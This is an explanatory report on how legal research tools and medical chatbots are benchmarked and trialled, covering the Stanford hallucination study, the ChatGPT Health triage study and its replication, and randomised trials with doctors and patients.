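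The study did not test CoCounsel, so it provides no direct evidence about Casetext's claim. Thomson Reuters told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that AI-Assisted Research contained none of CoCounsel's technology, then clarified that "innovations from Casetext" had gone into the tool through a shared platform (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters*, 2024).

Thomson Reuters has since advertised "over 95% accuracy" for professional AI built on databases such as Westlaw. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool would have reached only 67% even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, so a different scoring rule cannot by itself explain the gap. Easier questions or later improvements might explain it, but a lawyer would need to see the questions and how the company scored the answers to judge that.

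### Whether hard questions give a rate for ordinary work

Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose. They argued that lawyers most need research help where courts disagree or the law has just changed, and that the vendors had not limited their claims to easy questions. Hard questions are therefore a good way to test a company's claim that it has eliminated hallucinations, since even a few clear failures disprove it.

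The Stanford test is not a good way to estimate how often a typical lawyer will get a bad answer, and the researchers say their rates are not such an estimate. That frequency depends on what lawyers ask, which only the vendors know. If, for example, a fifth of a lawyer's questions were as hard as Stanford's, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of those and 2% of the others, the overall rate would be 5%. Even at that rate, a lawyer who asked 20 questions a week would get about one bad answer a week.

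The results by question type also suggest that trick questions were not the main source of the 17% and 33% hallucination rates. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which were most obviously designed to mislead them. Hallucination rates were high for general research questions, including bar exam questions, and slightly higher for questions specific to a place or time. The rate in ordinary work was therefore probably lower than the published one, but there is little reason to think it was close to zero.

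Stanford's headline accurately referred to "1 out of 6 (or More) Benchmarking Queries", but later accounts often leave out "benchmarking". Blake, for instance, reports the 17% as one error in six on "verifiable legal questions", which makes it sound like a rate for legal work in general.

### The Vals AI reports of 2025

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, came closer to testing ordinary work. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents, but left legal research for later. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that CoCounsel, by then a Thomson Reuters product, beat the human lawyers it was compared with in all four tasks it entered. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every part of the study except legal research.

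Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the research report that followed in October, included neither company. It compared ChatGPT with Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, three smaller legal products. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI also says that at least one participant is a customer.

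Large law firms supplied 200 questions meant to represent everyday practice, and Vals AI later discarded one. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

| | Accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal AI products | 78–81% | 74–78% for all four AI products |
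| ChatGPT | 80% | (included above) |
| Lawyers without AI | 71% | 69% |

Accuracy counts for half of the overall score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was as accurate as the specialised products, but the specialised products scored an average of six points higher on sources. Access to a legal database therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

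Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors could still get two, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. A product would score 80% if four-fifths of its answers were perfect and the rest got no points, or if two-fifths were perfect and the rest got two points each. The Stanford team would have counted any factual error as a hallucination, so the two studies' figures do not show whether the tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

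The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and lost points for omissions, but they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. They also did better when a question depended on context. For example, they recognised that a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California was about securities, and they got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% on it, and some took it to be about real estate. Alexi nevertheless advertised its nine-point lead in accuracy as a "13% relative advantage" over lawyers in a press release on Business Wire.

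LawSites (2025) reports that three law librarians tested two market leaders, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw Precision AI, along with Vincent AI on three research problems. They found all three products competent on basic questions but sometimes inconsistent, though three problems are far too few to give an error rate.

### Fifty-state surveys and other tests in 2026

The largest recent test of the two main vendors covers one specialised task, comparing the laws of all 50 states. Both vendors sell tools for this, and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor as the answer key. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

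The two tools made nearly opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave fewer false "yes" answers but found only 29% of the laws. Its answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When the researchers asked 24 of the questions again, three states at a time instead of all 50, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

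The researchers' own group had built STARA, a competing tool that scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that the government lawyers had missed many laws, and they raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the uncorrected 83% is the fairer figure to compare with 58% and 64%. A full correction might not have helped the commercial tools, because each law that both the government lawyers and a tool had missed would count as a new error for that tool.

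There are two other reasons not to read these scores as general error rates. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so it received much less explanation than the others, though a customer would face the same limit. Questions that compare the law across states are also unusually hard. In the Vals AI report, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

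Newer language models alone do not eliminate hallucination. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight experimental systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On data protection law, GPT-5 made such claims in 20% of its answers when paired with a keyword search and 36% when paired with a search that matches meaning.

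The rate also depends heavily on whether one counts answers or claims. GPT-5's answers with the keyword search contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of the claims were faulty. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.5% of claims as sound while one answer in five contained a fault. (The paper's figures need some caution, because for several systems a stricter count, which should never be higher than the main one, is higher.)

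### The 2024 rates and current products

The Stanford rates of 17% and 33% describe versions of the tools from spring 2024, so they can't be taken as the error rates of current products. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study, and LexisNexis released a second generation soon afterwards. The company said at that release that "our promise is not perfection", but still promised hallucination-free linked citations. According to Vaquill AI, a competitor, LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026 with a product that can use several newer language models, and Thomson Reuters now sells its research tool as part of CoCounsel Legal.

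The old figures still circulate. In November 2026, Blake reported a law firm's gains from Lexis+ AI alongside the Stanford study's 17% figure. The article dates that figure to 2025, when the study appeared in a journal. The newer products may well be much better, but no published test appears to have repeated the Stanford study on them.

Vendors have since made new claims. Thomson Reuters advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a phrase that gives no error rate to check. In July 2026, Thomson Reuters employees Hron and Schwarz announced in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* that the company's new model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 on a range of benchmarks. However, a model's benchmark score does not show how often a research tool built on it will cite the wrong case. The Stanford team kept half of its questions and answers unpublished so that developers could not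 train on them, and these could be used to test the current tools.

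## Written patient cases as tests of diagnosis and triage

Testing a medical product on real patients is slow and can put them at risk, so researchers often test it on *vignettes*, which are short written patient cases. Doctors write the cases or take them from journals, and decide the correct answer for each, which may be a diagnosis or a level of urgency. The researchers then give each case to the product and count how often it answers correctly.

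Companies and their critics both use written patient cases, for much the same reasons. These tests put no patients at risk, and their designers can include as many heart attacks as they want or change one detail, such as the patient's race, while keeping the rest fixed. The tests are also quick to run. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 answers from OpenAI's health chatbot within four days of its launch.

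Whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter, so the test leaves out a large part of a doctor's job. The choice of cases also affects the score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models sorted 50 vignettes by urgency with 89% accuracy. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. If only five had been emergencies, the same program would have scored 10%.

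### Microsoft's diagnostic system

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 19.9% for practising doctors. The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them to teach doctors.

The test was more realistic than an exam question that supplies all the facts. The doctor or program started with two or three sentences about the patient, and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file replied, revealing only the findings requested. If a requested test was not in the journal's report, this model made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another language model compared the final diagnosis with the published one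 and scored it from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct.

Microsoft used language models to supply information from the patient's file and to grade the diagnoses, and its checks found few problems with either. Doctors reviewed 508 of the replies about the file and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grade on five, four of which they thought had been graded too strictly.

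Microsoft's system is a set of instructions that makes an existing model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third looks for cheaper tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model ordered a brain scan and other tests and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser early and got the diagnosis right for $795.

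| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which alone scored 59 percentage points higher than they did. Microsoft's panel added at most seven more points and contributed more by cutting costs. No single setting provided both the full accuracy gain and the full savings, since the one that reached 85.5% accuracy cost more than twice as much as the doctors did.

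The doctors were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because a search could have turned up the published case and its answer. The precaution was sensible, but it means the 19.9% measures how well generalists diagnose alone and from memory, on cases the journal chose partly for their difficulty. In practice, they would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The paper explains all this, but its abstract gives the comparison without mentioning the ban.

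The ban on using their usual references probably exaggerated the gap between the doctors and the system rather than creating it. With those references, the doctors would have had to more than quadruple their score to match the system, and the best of them got 41%. The system probably didn't rely on memorised answers either, because it did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

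A more serious limitation is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a minor complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in every patient could do well on this test but order many needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic.

### HealthBench and the launch of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's main medical benchmark, HealthBench, scores written advice instead of diagnoses. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 262 doctors listed types of situation, which OpenAI turned into 5,000 artificial conversations. Each conversation has a *rubric*, a list of things a good reply should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A language model checks the reply against the rubric, and the score is the points earned as a share of those available.

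Scoring conversations with a rubric covers qualities that an exam misses, such as whether the reply is clear and asks for missing information, but it combines them into one score. Suppose the rubric for a conversation about chest pain has 20 points, 8 of them for telling the person to call an ambulance. A reply that did everything else would score 60% despite omitting the most important advice. An average over thousands of conversations therefore doesn't measure how often the product misses an emergency.

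OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT to which users can connect their medical records, on 7 January 2026. In its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said that it evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, whose rubrics prioritise safety and "appropriate escalation of care", and that the result was "support that people can trust". It also said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI did not give a HealthBench score. Like Casetext with its 4,000 hours of testing, it described its work without giving outsiders a result to check.

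### Where the 52% came from

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether ChatGPT Health would send people with an emergency to hospital. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They gave the product each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

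Three doctors independently used published guidelines to assign each vignette a level of urgency, and they agreed closely. Level A meant staying at home and watching the symptoms, B meant an appointment in the next few weeks, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department at once. For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and the headline figures exclude those vignettes.

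The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct answer, and they covered just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each ran under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers, of which 33 were not urgent enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the breakdown in their supplement:

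| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | | 33 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. One of the journal's reviewers also pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so each one was not really a new test. The 64 answers are therefore closer to four observations than to 64.

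The same reviewer had earlier questioned the small number of emergencies, so the researchers tested four more textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. If the original set had included stroke instead of asthma, the headline under-triage rate would have been 8%.

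The 17% isn't a good estimate either. The extra cases were textbook emergencies, which are the easiest to recognise, and the researchers ran them more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the product. Six hand-picked illnesses can't show how often a product misses emergencies in general, but they did reveal a worrying failure. ChatGPT Health advised a wait of up to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers about one patient with asthma, who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. At least one answer mentioned the patient's mildly raised carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but said this did not prove immediate danger.

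ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could safely have watched at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. The rate was 34% when the vignettes included measurements and 95% when they left them out. For a sore throat with a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the product correctly advised staying at home every time. Without the test result, it told the patient to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers. The study counted these answers as errors, even though nothing in the message ruled out strep.

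The study also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when a patient mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 41 of 224 answers. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no blood test results and in none when the message included normal results. That inconsistency is hard to defend, regardless of how urgency is ranked.

But the senior author made a stronger claim about the banner in Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients who had a method in mind, 24% of answers to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of answers to the one patient with only passive thoughts. The researchers had told the journal's reviewers that "no systematic relationship emerged" between the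 banner and severity.

### How the figure spread

Mount Sinai's press release said that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It mentioned the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions but not that this result came from four vignettes. It also said that about 40 million people used the tool daily, but according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), that is how many people ask ChatGPT as a whole about health each day. ChatGPT Health had a waiting list and, according to OpenAI, a small group of early users.

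Other publications repeated the 52% figure or added new errors. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* repeated it to family doctors without saying that it came from only four of the 60 vignettes. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reported that ChatGPT had often told emergency patients to stay home, but all 33 answers told them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, stated that use of the product "has led to undertriage", though the study involved no real patients.

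IBM's 93% for Watson and Mount Sinai's 52% for ChatGPT Health are both correctly calculated, but they suggest much more than the cases behind them can support. Alarming figures therefore need as much scrutiny as flattering ones, though readers may be less inclined to question them when they come from a hospital with no product to sell.

### Changing the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to answer with a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. It had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question. A reviewer doubted that patients write prompts like this and suggested letting the product answer freely. The researchers replied that they had not tested any other wording, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

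Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format of an evaluation affects its results. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region. One of the researchers, Enrico Coiera, had reviewed the methods of the Watson breast cancer study.

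The researchers began with 17 cases of their own, including a patient with an asthma attack who should go to the emergency department. Each model answered the asthma case 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in free text.

| Model | Emergency advice, letter | Emergency advice, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
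| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is limited evidence that forcing models to answer with a letter makes them seem dangerous when they are not. It comes from a single case, which a language model wrote under a doctor's direction, and the pattern did not hold in the Mount Sinai vignettes.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave all 60 vignettes to six models in four formats. Each format used either the original wording or a version rewritten to sound like a patient's message, and asked for either a multiple-choice letter or a free-text answer. A doctor checked that the rewriting preserved the facts and the urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

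| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Own words | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Own words | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Here the models looked worse when they answered freely. Overall accuracy changed little, but under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. This seems to be mainly because the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". When the message described ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The models that converted free answers to the scale often recorded this advice as C, the 24-to-48-hour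 level. Every free answer that counted as under-triage was a C.

About 60% of the free answers made the advice conditional on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question, but the test never allowed a reply. Advice such as "go now if your sugar is above 250" may be good, but it doesn't fit on a four-letter scale.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may reflect a real change in the models' advice, because the models produced a new answer for each format. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, which contained only the first experiment, they blamed the format and "not model capability". They weakened this to "not only model capability" after the second experiment.

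They also question whether the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. The doctor who audited a sample of the answers did not think so. If C had been acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would have been 16% (5 of 32), with all five errors in ketoacidosis cases. One doctor's view against three who had worked from asthma guidelines does not overturn the answer key, but it suggests that part of the 52% reflects disagreement between doctors.

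### Whether the replication clears ChatGPT Health

The main replication tested other models and used only one of the 16 conditions for each vignette, so the 17% figure should not be taken as ChatGPT Health's true rate of missed emergencies. Under that condition, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in one of only four answers, or 25%.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a better comparison. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two models on all 16 versions of the symptoms-only emergency vignettes, keeping the original wording and the requirement to answer with a letter.

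| | Asthma patients sent to emergency | Ketoacidosis patients sent to emergency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for every asthma case in the same format, so the format alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health did so for only one. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may partly explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than ChatGPT Health on ketoacidosis, almost entirely because of prompts with an anchoring statement, such as a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. It recommended the emergency department for only one of the eight prompts with such a statement, compared with all eight without one.

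### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in the real world. In Medical Economics' fuller account, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

The objection is reasonable, and the number of questions in the free answers supports it. But a real conversation may also go worse than a vignette. Users leave out facts that a doctor would have written down, and Lin cites a trial in which chatbots did much worse when members of the public did the typing. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real performance is unlikely to be better than their 52%. Neither side had measured real performance, though OpenAI was in the best position to do so because it has the conversations.

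OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with doctors who wrote their own replies to health questions. Unlike the doctors in Microsoft's study, these had unlimited time and could use the internet, though not AI. A separate panel of doctors rated the model's replies higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs. This comparison is much fairer than Microsoft's, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel's preference for the model's replies doesn't show how often the model misses emergencies.

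The following month OpenAI began offering the health feature to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that all its GPT-5.6 models outscored GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of the benchmark. The January results do not cover these models.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% in other tests, though the lowest may reflect a definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. Judging these tools also requires a comparison with human performance, but neither the Mount Sinai study nor its replication tested nurses or other doctors on the vignettes. They might not have done well. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level of urgency as doctors for 53% of children, while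 the now outdated GPT-4o did so for 76%.

As with the exam questions, the chatbots' stated confidence did little to help identify mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. In every case, the chatbot rated its confidence as high. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

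Some researchers are trying to make the cases closer to real use. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* draws on records from Germany's medical on-call service, so its cases could match the mix of complaints people call about. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients who reply over several turns, in more than one language and sometimes unhelpfully. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would prefer to script the patient's replies in advance, so that the model being tested could ask questions without another language model inventing the answers.

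## Controlled trials with doctors, lawyers and patients

OpenAI objected to the ChatGPT Health study because patients normally have a conversation with a chatbot instead of giving it a finished case. Several research groups have tested how well people do when they have such conversations. In a *randomised trial*, researchers use chance to decide who gets an AI tool and who works without it, then compare the two groups. If people chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic or most able might pick the tool and make it look better than it is. With enough people, chance spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

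A controlled trial measures how much better or worse people perform with the tool than without it, and a hospital or law firm is paying for that difference. A benchmark score for the model alone can overstate or understate the benefit. A model that scores 95% adds nothing if its users ignore it or leave out the facts it needs, and a mediocre one may help if it catches mistakes that people tend to make.

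### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read medical scenarios as if they were the patient, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

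When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it named one in a little under half of its answers.

| Where the researchers looked | Share with a relevant condition |
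|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 95% |
| Conversation between model and user | 69% |
| User's final answer | about a third |

Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model made its suggestions, and by about 35 more between the suggestions and the user's answer. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

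Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The 95% and 34% figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model told to name every relevant condition may well have listed more. The gap was also much smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and participants about 43%, with no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group.

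Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same illnesses while their users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they struggled with different scenarios than people did. Their responses also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Researchers who test chatbots on simulated patients should therefore check the results against real users.

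The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients know their symptoms without having to read about them, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse than the participants did.

### Doctors with a language model

An early trial found no clear benefit from giving doctors access to a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, the true effect of access could have been anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

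*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), another review from the same month, calls this the only randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. But at least three others had come out by then, and all found gains.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that doctors in the first trial had lacked practice at prompting. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to work through each case with the doctor, and tested two versions of this setup. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 60 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists.

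| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row. All 60 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the training course, so the trial measured what the model added for trained doctors. The result is sometimes taken as evidence for training, but the trial would have needed an untrained group to show what the course added. Sánchez describes another trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors with similar training.

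The kidney trial gives the most detail about how doctors respond to a model. Doctors in the AI group answered each case alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, a gain of 32 points. But the control group scored 37.2% without help, so the AI group's first answers were surprisingly poor. Doctors in the AI group had less experience (a median of 10 years, against 15) and may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the two groups is the safer estimate of the benefit, but even that may be more than a doctor would gain in practice, because the control group had no access to other references.

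Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that just 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, and GPT-5 probably agreed with most of them, so the trial provides little evidence about how often doctors follow bad advice.

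Doctors have also done better with a language model in trials of other tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with only their usual references. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the gain. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found an improvement with GPT-4o among 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. A language model now usually helps doctors on written cases, but less than its own score would suggest.

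### OpenAI and Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. In early 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer types. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

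Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers at 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given the tool to half of them. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, employed 7 of the 18 authors and selected the 108 doctors who rated the records. Those doctors did not know which officers had the tool. (The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.)

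In a random sample of 5,666 visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These gains are worthwhile for a tool that adds little work, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where officers had it.

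The software achieved this only alongside a campaign to encourage its use. In the first month, when officers had training but little encouragement, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed champions at each clinic and showed officers how they ranked at dealing with red warnings. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved dropped to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings without displaying them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic that bought the tool without such a campaign might see much less benefit.

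More seriously, the raters saw only the written record. The tool prompts officers to record more, for instance by showing a red warning when vital signs are missing, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking. Penda also phoned patients after eight days and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

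### Better notes without clearly better health

In a second trial at Penda, the main outcome was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

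The researchers counted a *treatment failure* if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

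The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group but only 401 to the control group. Neither result is strong enough to show a difference. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is fair in absolute terms, since only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. But the results are also consistent with the tool preventing almost half of those failures. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was likely to miss a smaller effect.

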